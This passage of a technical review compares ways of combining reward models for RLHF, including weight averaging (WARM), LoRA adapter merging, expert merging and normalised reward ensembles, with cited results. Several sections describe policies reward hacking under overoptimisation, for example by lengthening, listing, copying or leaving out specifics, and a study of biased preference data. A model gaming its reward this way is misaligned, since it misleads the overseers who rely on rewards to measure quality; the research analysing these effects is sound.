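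Ramé and colleagues also note that a network with L layers would give p to the power L instead of p². If this held exactly, 30 layers would cut the coefficient of a feature that 90% of runs learn to 0.04, and merged reward models would be nearly useless, which they are not. The p² result is therefore best treated as showing the direction of the effect, while its size has to be measured by experiment.

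### When suppressing rare features does harm

A feature that few runs learn can also be the right one. Some errors appear in only a few training comparisons, so only some runs learn to recognise them, while every run learns an easy shortcut such as preferring long answers.

Suppose ten reward models compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one. All ten reward length, which lowers the correct answer's margin by 1 point. Three also detect the error, which raises the margin by 4 points. Reward averaging gives a margin of 0.3 × 4 − 1 = +0.2 and selects the correct answer. In the two-layer model, weight averaging gives 0.3² × 4 − 1 = −0.64 and selects the wrong one.

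Ramé and colleagues acknowledge half of this problem when they note that a merged model will probably rely on summary length if every member does. Reward averaging preserves this common-mode error too. The example shows that weight averaging can also make a shared shortcut stronger relative to rarer knowledge.

The same arithmetic is worrying when the members represent different people. Ramé and colleagues suggest merging reward models trained on data from different groups of labellers. If 30% of the members have learned a concern and the rest have not learned it at all, reward averaging keeps 30% of its full effect on the reward, and weight averaging keeps 9%.

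### The summarisation experiments

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on TL;DR, a dataset of 123,000 Reddit posts with candidate summaries. Variants of GPT-3 wrote the training summaries. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, labeled the preferences; it reasoned step by step and was given each pair in both orders. The reward models were much smaller, at the PaLM-XXS size. To test them under changed conditions, the researchers built 92,000 more comparisons from summaries by several other language models.

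To study wrong labels, they swapped 25% of the training labels and compared weight averaging with reward averaging for pairs of models:

| Comparisons | Weight averaging relative to reward averaging |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | Agrees much less often with the wrong labels |
| Training pairs with correct labels | Slightly less accurate |
| Held-out pairs from the same source | Similar or slightly more accurate |
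| Pairs from other language models | More accurate |

The pattern fits the account of rare features, since the merged network memorises less of its training data, good and bad, and does better on new data. But merging doesn't remove memorisation. In the main comparison, the models ranked about 77% of held-out pairs correctly, so without memorising they should have agreed with only about 23% of the swapped labels. All versions agreed with 45% to 49%. The benefit on new data is also modest, at most about two percentage points across the model pairs tested.

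They then used the reward models for best-of-n selection, with up to 8 summaries per post from a PaLM model and up to 1,000 from a T5 model. A larger, separately pretrained reward model, PaLM-XS, scored the chosen summaries, and this score served as the control reward. PaLM-XS ranked 80.1% of the unfamiliar comparisons correctly. Summaries chosen by WARM with two members had a higher control reward than those chosen by averaging the same two members' rewards, and WARM with six members did better still. Summaries chosen by WARM beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons, as judged by PaLM-L.

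In these runs with the T5 summaries, the second most accurate reward model selected better responses than the most accurate one, which counts against choosing a single reward model by its accuracy.

With WARM, the control reward peaked higher and collapsed later during reinforcement learning, but overoptimisation still occurred. Using ten members instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, possibly because the four added members were the least accurate.

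In the best-known result, which comes from this experiment, a policy trained for 3,500 steps on a WARM average of six reward models beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. PaLM-L was again the judge, and no human raters took part. PaLM-L had also labelled the reward models' training data, so the win rate measures how well the policy satisfies the labeller that the reward models were imitating.

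The 79.4% figure also doesn't compare WARM with reward averaging. To save computation, Ramé and colleagues ran reward averaging with only two members, while WARM used up to ten. If the members' errors were independent, averaging six members would cut the variance of the error to a sixth, and averaging two would cut it only to a half, whether one averaged weights or rewards. Some of WARM's lead over the two-member ensemble may therefore come from having more members. The fair comparison gives each method two members, and WARM won it in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It is unknown whether WARM would beat a six-member ensemble.

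Ramé and colleagues chose which reward models to include by ranking them on the same unfamiliar comparisons that served as the test set, which inflates the accuracies reported on it. The best KL penalty was lower for WARM than for a single reward model, which they take as a sign that WARM resists overoptimisation and so lets the policy move further from its starting point. But the two-layer model also predicts that merging shrinks the rewards, and smaller rewards would call for a smaller penalty even if the merged model were no more reliable.

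### Later tests of WARM

An independent test found a smaller difference between the methods. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences on the latest policy's responses, training a new reward model and optimising the policy again. In each round, they used the newest reward model alone, averaged the rewards of all the models so far, or averaged their weights. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters, and they ran most settings with eight random seeds.

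With reward models of 70 million parameters, weight averaging and reward averaging did not differ significantly, except at medium KL distances from the starting policy. Averaging the rewards did not significantly improve on using the newest model alone. Training one reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best.

This is only a partial failure to replicate WARM, because the set-up did not follow all of WARM's rules. The members had learned from responses by different policies, as Wolf and colleagues point out. They also began with a randomly initialised reward head, whereas WARM uses one that is already trained. The reward models were also tiny. With 160 million parameters, reward averaging improved a great deal and came close to training on the pooled data.

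Other papers use WARM as a baseline for their own methods. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate fell as the reward rose. WARM reduced this drop, but the paper's own method, which transforms the reward of a single model, finished with the highest win rate. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) counted suspicious responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and found far fewer with WARM or reward ensembles than with one reward model, though some remained. Both papers propose competing methods, which could bias their comparisons, but both found that WARM reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

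Weight averaging can help least when the preference data are at fault. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to include a particular keyword in its better answers and leave it out of its worse ones. When only one of two answers had the keyword, raters who cared only about quality nearly always chose that answer. Rewarding the keyword therefore helps any reward model fit such data, and WARM was among the methods that could not remove the bias without making the responses worse.

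### Averaging LoRA adapters

The term "the weights" becomes ambiguous when developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. If W is 4,000 × 4,000 and the rank is 16, then B is 4,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,000, so LoRA trains 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

There are now two ways to average M adapters. Averaging the corrections themselves gives (1/M) Σ B_i A_i, which is ordinary weight averaging for the matrix W. Averaging the two factors separately and then multiplying them gives

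(1/M Σ B_i)(1/M Σ A_j) = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j B_i A_j.

Each member's own correction now has a coefficient of 1/M² instead of 1/M. The rest of the sum is cross terms, which pair one member's B with another's A, combinations that never occurred in training.

The problem occurs even when A and B are single numbers. If one adapter has B = 2 and A = 3 and the other has B = 1 and A = 1, their corrections are 6 and 1, with a mean of 3.5. Averaging the factors gives 1.5 × 2 = 3. Flipping both signs in the second adapter, to B = −1 and A = −1, leaves its correction and the model's behavior unchanged, but averaging the factors now gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary choice in how the adapter stores its correction.

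Averaging the factors is exact if all members have the same A, because the average of B_i A then equals the average B times A. Developers who freeze A at a shared starting value can therefore safely average the B matrices. Otherwise they should average the products. The average of M corrections of rank r can have rank M·r, so it may not fit in an adapter of the original size, but developers can add it to W instead.

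Published formulas don't always specify whether to average the LoRA factors or their products. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, merges two image-generating policies by adding half of each one's "LoRA parameter deltas", which could mean either.

### Merging experts within one reward model

WARM still requires M training runs. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), whose method dates from December 2025, gets its members from a single run. It starts with a fine-tuned language model and makes eight copies of each feed-forward block it converts. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token and supplies 75% of the block's output. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven copies to supply the remaining 25%. After training this larger network on preference data, it averages the eight copies back into one block, again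 with 75% of the weight on the shared expert. All the copies start from the same fine-tuned weights, the condition that made averaging work for WARM.

Fu and Xue divide the remaining 25% among the other seven experts, using weights learned from 1,000 comparisons. Each expert starts with about 3.6%. The weights are trained for at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. If this training uses the Adam optimiser, as the rest of their training does, no expert's share can rise much above 3.7%, so the result is close to a fixed average.

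The clearest gain is in speed. With the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the merged model scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model. An ensemble of four separate reward models took 1,544 milliseconds, and the eight-expert network before merging took 914. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one for a single reward model and four for the ensemble.

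The evidence on quality is more mixed. Fu and Xue trained policies on each reward model and had GPT-4.1 nano compare their responses:

| Merged model, by routed experts used per token in training | Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Six | Average of four rewards | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Four | Average of four rewards | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |

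The six-expert version narrowly beat reward averaging, and the four-expert version narrowly lost to it. Both generally earned higher control rewards than a three-member WARM during training. But the control model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, and the paper gives no win rates against WARM.

The baselines were also weak. The single TinyLlama reward model picked the preferred answer in only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, worse than guessing. Averaging four rewards raised this to 55.0%, and the six-expert merged model reached 57.6%. Merging also did not always protect against overoptimisation. With six experts, the merged model's control reward peaked and then declined, while the unmerged network's generally kept rising.

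### Merging models with different objectives

All these methods combine models that estimate the same thing. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead merges value models with different objectives, such as helpfulness and humour. Value models are related to reward models, but they predict, for each possible next token, how good the finished response will be. At every step, the method multiplies the language model's probability for each token by an exponential of the token's predicted value, then chooses the token with the highest product.

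Running one value model per objective and averaging the predictions is slow, so Xie and colleagues averaged the weights instead. They did this for value models trained directly by regression and for implicit ones computed from the log-ratio between a tuned policy and its reference. The table gives the hypervolume, which measures how large a range of score combinations the results match or beat. The merged columns show plain weight averaging.

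| Objectives | Regression, separate | Regression, merged | Implicit, separate | Implicit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and humorous | 10.952 | 10.088 | 9.647 | 9.614 |
| Helpful and harmless | 7.175 | 7.036 | 7.118 | 7.022 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 2.582 | 2.501 | 2.636 | 2.676 |

Merging implicit value models changed the hypervolume by less than 2% in either direction. Merging regression models always lowered it, by 8% in the case of helpfulness and humour. But merging nearly halved the time needed to generate a response. A more elaborate merging method slightly raised all three results for the implicit models, to 9.654, 7.168 and 2.724.

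Hypervolume can miss distortions in how a merged model applies the user's weights. Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on humour. In the two-layer model, features that only one of the value models has learned would get coefficients of 0.64 and 0.04, a ratio of 16 to 1 instead of the 4 to 1 the user asked for. The same trade-offs would still be available, but at different settings. Xie and colleagues checked that raising the weight on an objective raised its score, and merged models passed this test at least as often as separate ones, but the test doesn't show whether the results were in proportion to the weights.

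### Adding knowledge from other domains

Weight averaging can also combine models whose outputs have no meaningful average. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) merged a general reward model with a language model fine-tuned on mathematics. The mathematics model produces text, not rewards, but both models descend from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, so their internal layers match. The merged network takes 35% of each internal weight from the mathematics model and 65% from the reward model, and it keeps the reward model's head.

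Merging the reward model with a model called MAmmoTH raised accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a test set of comparisons for reward models, from 68.2% to 85.2%. Accuracy on code rose from 78.9% to 84.1%. Accuracy fell slightly elsewhere, including from 47.6% to 44.7% on difficult chat comparisons. When the merged model chose among 16 answers to school mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. A similar merger with a code model left results on programming problems unchanged at 17.2%.

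A reward model based on Mistral, another family of language models, gained even more on RewardBench mathematics, from 55.0% to 85.0%, but only 2.4 points when choosing answers. Benchmark accuracy therefore seems a poor guide to the size of the practical gain. Accuracy falls when too much of the weight comes from the domain model, and Lin and colleagues recommend taking between 20% and 50% from it. They did not use the merged models for reinforcement learning, so how the models perform under heavy optimisation is unknown.

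A follow-up from the same group shows a limit of plain averaging. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) merged a text-only reward model with a version of Llama that can read images. They wanted to build a reward model for answers about pictures without any new training. On VL-RewardBench, a set of comparisons involving images, guessing gives 50%. The image model alone scored 42.9% and the text reward model alone scored 38.9%. Averaging their weights gave 51.0%, barely better than guessing.

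Task vectors worked better. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the pretrained model it came from. Li and colleagues scaled both task vectors by the same factor, between 0.5 and 1, and added them to the pretrained weights, which gave 57.9%. DARE, a method that drops part of each task vector and scales up the rest, raised this to 59.7%. The same merged model scored 44.5% without the images, so it does use them.

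The two-layer model may explain why plain averaging did badly here. In an equal average, a skill that only one of the two models has keeps half of its strength in each layer, and so a quarter overall. Adding both task vectors at full strength avoids that loss, because the coefficients don't have to sum to one. The best method still varied with the task. When the merged models chose among eight answers to questions about text in images, those merged with TIES, another way of trimming task vectors, got 64.2% right, compared with 58.8% for DARE and 54.7% for plain averaging.

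## Averaging scalar rewards

Reward averaging uses only the reward models' outputs, so it can combine models of any size and architecture. But the outputs have to be comparable, and by default they aren't, because each model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt and scores from different models span different ranges.

### The arbitrary constant

Eisenstein and colleagues write the constant as C(x) because it can be any function of the prompt. Two models can make identical predictions while one gives scores near 0 and the other near 50, and the gap can vary from prompt to prompt.

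Adding a constant C_i(x) to each model i's reward doesn't change how the mean ranks responses to the same prompt, because every response's mean reward shifts by the average of the C_i(x). The optimal policy also stays the same, because Z(x) absorbs the shift. The constants can change how the median, the minimum and the standard deviation rank responses, because these compare one member's score with another's.

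For example, three reward models give response A scores of 4, 2 and 0, and give response B scores of −1, 1 and 3. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores changes none of its predictions, but it changes the ensemble's output:

| Rule | A | B | A, after the shift | B, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 5.33 | 4.33 |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
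| Standard deviation | 1.63 | 1.63 | 6.18 | 3.40 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.37 | −0.63 | −0.85 | 0.93 |

Before the shift, the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation all favour A. After it, only the mean does. Judged by the standard deviations, the models also appear to disagree much more about A than about B, but only because of the constant.

Even the mean is unreliable for comparisons across prompts. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly but scores the worse response to the first prompt far above the better response to the second. This is a problem for developers who apply one cut-off to all prompts, for instance to choose responses for a training set.

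### Differences in scale

Training does determine the scale of a Bradley–Terry model's rewards, because doubling every margin changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the loss. The scale depends on how consistent the raters were, but also on how long training lasted, since a model that already ranks its training pairs correctly can keep lowering the loss by widening its margins. Rewards from models trained in other ways, such as by regression on ratings from 1 to 5, aren't on a log-odds scale.

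In a plain mean, a reward model with a wider scale has more influence. Suppose two models each score A above B by 0.5, and a third, whose margins are typically ten times as wide, scores B above A by 2. The mean margin of A over B is −0.33, so B ranks higher. Dividing the third model's margin by ten changes the mean to +0.27, so A ranks higher.

*CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards, two of them closely correlated and the third on a wider scale. The third reward's variance makes up 91% of the variance of the sum.

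### Putting rewards on a common scale

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the arbitrary constant during training, by adding a penalty to the loss:

η · (r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r))², with η = 0.01.

Adding a constant c to both scores changes their sum by 2c but doesn't change the margin, so the penalty can fix the constant without affecting the preference between the two responses. Xu and colleagues apply the penalty to the mean of the two scores, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses it for a 4-billion-parameter reward model that grades mathematical reasoning. Models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factually consistent" or "inconsistent", have no free constant, so they don't need the penalty.

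The penalty pulls the average reward of each training pair towards zero, however good or bad the responses are. This works well for reward models trained on the same pairs, because they then share a zero point. A model trained on pairs of excellent responses and one trained on pairs of poor responses would still have different zero points. The penalty also doesn't put the models' rewards on the same scale.

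Standardising each reward model's scores within a prompt removes both the constant and the scale. *DARC* (2026) subtracts the model's mean score over the candidate responses and divides by the standard deviation of those scores. This requires scoring all the candidates first, which best-of-n already does.

However, standardisation discards how strongly a model prefers one response. With only two candidates, every nonzero margin becomes +1.41 or −1.41, so averaging the standardised scores amounts to a majority vote. In the earlier example, with margins of 5, −2 and −2, plain reward averaging favours A, but the mean standardised margin is −0.47, so B wins by two models to one.

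Standardisation also amplifies noise on prompts where all the responses are about equally good. Suppose the noise in a reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 across the responses to a prompt, 94% of the variance in the scores comes from quality, but if it has a standard deviation of 0.1, only 4% does. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives the two prompts equal influence on training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument about GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that standardises rewards within each prompt's group of responses. In its experiments with a Bradley–Terry style reward, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gave better and more varied responses.

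The order of standardising and adding rewards also matters. GRPO normally adds the rewards first, then standardises the total. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, this gives the responses −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second wins on both rewards or wins on one and ties on the other. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward before adding, so the second response gets +1.41 for winning on both and +0.71 for winning on one.

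Equal scales don't guarantee equal influence, however. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards reinforce each other in the sum. If two of three standardised rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent of both, their covariances with the sum are 1.9, 1.9 and 1. An ensemble with two near-copies of one model therefore gives that model's scores more influence.

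A third remedy is to estimate fixed constants on held-out data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) subtracts a constant μ_j from the scores of model j and divides by another constant, τ_j, both estimated on data kept apart from training, search and evaluation. This preserves the difference between prompts where the responses vary a lot and those where they barely vary. It doesn't remove offsets that change from prompt to prompt, which can also distort the scale. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts but its offsets have a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, the overall standard deviation is 3.2. Dividing by 3.2 would shrink the model's margins to about a third of what they should be.

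Afrin and Shihab also warn that converting scores to ranks doesn't make them suitable for adding. If equal differences in a model's score don't correspond to equal differences in quality, we have to learn a mapping from its scores to a common target. Isotonic regression does this by fitting the best curve that never decreases. Xu and colleagues centre the scores to make them comparable across prompts, then use isotonic regression to estimate how often responses with a given score were chosen. For Bradley–Terry models, a simpler option is to divide each model's margins by one number, chosen so that the resulting probabilities match held-out preferences. The arbitrary constants cancel in the margins, so they can't bias the fit.

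### Ensembles with different seeds

In December 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues published the most detailed early study of reward averaging. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed in random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

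They built ensembles of five from these. The members of a pretraining ensemble have different pretraining seeds, while those of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent summaries of news articles.

For best-of-n, they measured how often the larger control reward model scored the selected response above an ordinary response from the original policy. These are the win rates for 3-billion-parameter reward models, with 64 candidates for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue:

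| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds | Dialogue, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Single reward models had average win rates of 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue, so every ensemble improved on them. The plain mean had the highest win rate in each column. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with small models on summaries. At 220 million parameters, for example, the pretraining ensemble won 73.1% of comparisons when it used the mean minus the standard deviation and 72.1% when it used the mean.

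With the language model PaLM 2 as a second judge, single reward models also scored significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds again had an advantage on summaries, but the types of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

Using different pretraining seeds helps when averaging rewards because models with the same pretraining make similar mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues selected the best of 64 summaries with one 3-billion-parameter model and had other models score the choice. The selecting model scored its choice 2.21 higher than a random summary. The gain was 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed and 1.68 when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the scoring models had different pretraining, but only about a tenth when they had the same.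 Two models with the same pretraining seed chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models with different seeds.

### Reinforcement learning against an ensemble

Ensembles made the most difference when optimisation was strong. The table gives the control reward after reinforcement learning on dialogue using the smallest reward models. The KL penalty weakens from left to right.

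| Training reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean, fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean, pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, pretraining seeds | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

With a single reward model, the control reward fell each time the penalty became weaker. With the pretraining ensemble, it peaked higher and then fell less. Subtracting the standard deviation made the results worse at all three settings.

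With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the weakest penalty, β = 0.01, a single model gave a control reward of 2.25 on dialogue. The pretraining ensemble gave 2.65 with the mean and 2.69 with the mean minus the standard deviation. On Reddit summaries, the corresponding rewards were 1.73, 2.37 and 2.40. Fine-tuning ensembles came close, giving 2.56 on dialogue and 2.36 on summaries with the mean. Under a strong penalty, β = 0.3, a single model and both kinds of ensemble all gave about 0.76 on dialogue, since the policy had hardly changed and there was little to exploit.

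Evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with the control model, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues were therefore less optimistic about ensembles than Thomas Coste and colleagues, who had tested them earlier in 2023 with synthetic preference labels.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the members share. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five such errors by comparing the trained policies' responses with the preference data:

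- **Lists:** About 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half were, and three of its five members had the same effect when used alone.
- **Length:** Reddit summaries became twice as long, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- **Copying:** The longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length.
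- **Brevity:** Training for factual consistency had the opposite effect on length, and news summaries became very short.
- **Vagueness:** News summaries also left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims contains fewer errors.

Ensembles gave only small improvements on the news task, and the type of seed made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less. More generally, they suggest that ensemble members share errors because they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, though they tend to disagree near it.

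### The cost of each member

The memory and computation needed for five reward models could instead be used for a single larger one, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In best-of-n, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds had a win rate of 85.0% on Reddit summaries and 79.2% on dialogue. A single 3-billion-parameter model, with slightly fewer parameters in total, had 85.3% and 77.9%. Small reward models seem to benefit more from increased size than from ensembling. Five 220-million-parameter models had win rates of 72.1% on summaries and 75.2% on dialogue, compared with 79.2% and 75.9% for one 770-million-parameter model.

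Pretraining each member separately is out of reach for most developers of large models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared three cheaper designs, all of which start from one pretrained model. If the main network has M parameters, each linear reward head has L and each LoRA adapter has A, then k members need:

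| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) |
| Shared network, separate heads | M + kL |
| Shared network, separate heads and LoRA adapters | M + kL + kA |

For three members built on a 7-billion-parameter model, the first design needs about 21 billion parameters, or 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The others need little more than 7 billion parameters, since heads and adapters are small. Separate heads can score a response in a single pass, but LoRA still needs one pass per member because each adapter changes the network's internal states.

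Zhang and colleagues built ensembles of three reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, using separate models, LoRA adapters or separate heads. GPT-4 compared the responses produced with best-of-n and PPO against those of a GPT-3 baseline, and all three designs beat a single reward model. Separate models and LoRA adapters did best in best-of-n. Separate models took too much memory to use with PPO, where LoRA did better than separate heads. On MT-Bench, which grades answers in two-turn conversations out of 10, policies trained with LoRA ensembles scored 4.35 and those trained with separate heads scored 4.20. The reported uncertainties are about 0.1 each, so LoRA's lead is uncertain. Averaging the rewards worked about as well as using a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean.

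LoRA alone did not work, because the underlying language model had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole network with all the heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters on a second, human-labeled one. LoRA members therefore share much of their reward training as well as their pretraining.

The mean of several linear heads is itself a linear head, so after training, averaging the rewards from heads on a shared network is equivalent to using one reward model with a single head. Any benefit must come from training the heads together. For fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in each head's weights, so heads trained for a long time on the same data move towards the same predictions. They can keep their initial differences only in directions in weight space that the training comparisons don't constrain.

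The minimum of several linear heads is not linear, so it avoids the first problem. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used the minimum of three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter network and trained a policy of the same size with PPO. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the results. Training against the shared network gave a gold reward similar to training against three separate reward models, and both reduced overoptimisation compared with a single model. The shared network needed only one pass over the preference data, compared with three for each separate model.

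### When a weaker member helps

These studies from 2023 and 2024 averaged rewards from models of similar quality, since the models shared an architecture and training data. Developers can now combine public reward models that differ in size, training data and quality, but a plain mean gives the weakest model the same weight as the best.

A simple calculation shows when this pays off. Suppose two models give the true quality plus an error, on the same scale. The second model's error has t times the standard deviation of the first's, and the errors have correlation ρ. The mean of the two is more accurate than the first model alone only if

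t² + 2ρt < 3.

If the two models' errors are independent, the second model's errors can be up to 1.73 times as large as the first's and averaging will still help. The limit falls to 1.30 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.11 at 0.8. Averaging models that make similar mistakes therefore helps only if they are almost equally good.

Error correlations of around 0.5 seem realistic. Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four public reward models from three model families, relative to a held-out reward model. Averaging all four reduced the error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would. Averaging J equally accurate models whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the result implies a correlation slightly above 0.5. At that correlation, averaging any number of models would reduce the variance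 less than averaging two independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because any error in the held-out model appears as an error that all four share.

*Judging the Judges* compared 4-billion-parameter policies trained on scores from either of two judges or on the mean of both. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the policy trained on the mean scored 0.307, between the 0.296 for training on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores alone and the 0.338 for DeepSeek-V3.1's. Excluding the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the 0.307 to 0.347. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the single-judge policies were closer, at 0.360 and 0.345, and the policy trained on the mean scored 0.363.

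The mean did better in *BaseReward*, where the members had different strengths. *BaseReward* (2025) trained two reward models that can read images, one from the Qwen family with 7 billion parameters and one from the InternVL family with 8 billion. It then tested several ways of combining their scores:

| Reward model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy on text only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 81.0% | 74.8% |
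| InternVL alone | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Plain mean | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 81.2% | 77.6% |
| Weighted by average margin | 80.4% | 77.7% |
| Plain mean with a third, text-only model | 82.6% | 82.7% |

The plain mean beat both models on images and came close to the better one on text. Weighting by average margin is a poor idea in any case, because it counts scale twice. A model whose margins are twice as wide already has twice the influence, and doubling its weight gives it four times the influence. The result for accuracy weights is harder to explain, since two models of similar accuracy should get similar weights, which should give nearly the same result as the plain mean. The team used only one model for reinforcement learning, to save computation, so these gains apply only to ranking responses.

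### Finding better weights

The benefit of unequal weights depends on how much the reward models differ and how well developers can measure the difference. Afrin and Shihab compared the plain mean of five public reward models with five alternatives: the best single model, the minimum, an uncertainty penalty, weights based on the error covariances, and CARE, a method that models the judges' shared errors. Each rule chose one of 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. The alternatives did so for 7.5% to 10.8%, and none of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. Using all five models did improve on using one, by 2.8 percentage points on average. The test had little power to separate the rules because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right.

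Weights matter much more when the models' quality varies widely. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to choose among answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The members' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Keeping only the best members improved on the plain mean by 3.6% on average. Learning a weight for each member improved on it by 7.8%, and by 11.2 percentage points at most.

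Learning those weights required knowing which test answers were correct. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues learned weights from only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average, which was more than the advantage over the plain mean. Their method, Weaver, needs few labels. It converts each score to a pass or a fail, discards unreliable members, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often each pair agrees. The estimate assumes that members' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. Reward models that tend to make the same errors violate this assumption, and their agreement leads Weaver to overestimate their accuracy.

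Dropping weak reward models from the ensemble is a simpler version of the same idea. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained image-editing models on an ensemble of image reward models, and removing one unreliable member improved the results even though it made the ensemble less diverse.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy and cut the computation for scoring by up to 99.97%. The small model outputs only the combined score, so users can't see how much the members' scores vary.

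## Averaging preference probabilities, votes and transformed rewards

Applying a strictly increasing function, such as cubing, to a reward model's scores doesn't change how the responses rank, so best-of-n with a single reward model still selects the same response. With several models, transforming the scores before averaging can change the ranking, because the transformation affects how much a strong preference counts relative to a weak one.

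In the worked example, three reward models prefer A to B by margins of 5, −2 and −2. The table shows how far each margin pulls the total away from indifference under three rules:

| Rule | Pull of the margin of 5 | Pull of each margin of −2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 5 | −2 | A |
| Mean preference probability | 0.49 | −0.38 | B |
| Majority vote | 0.5 | −0.5 | B |

Under the mean margin, the first model counts 2.5 times as much as each of the others. Averaging probabilities reduces that to 1.3 times, and voting makes all three count equally.

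Averaging σ(kΔ) over the models' margins Δ picks the same winner as the mean margin when k is close to zero, averages the preference probabilities when k = 1, and counts votes when k is very large. This average is A's share in the earlier mixture of policies, with k in place of 1/β.

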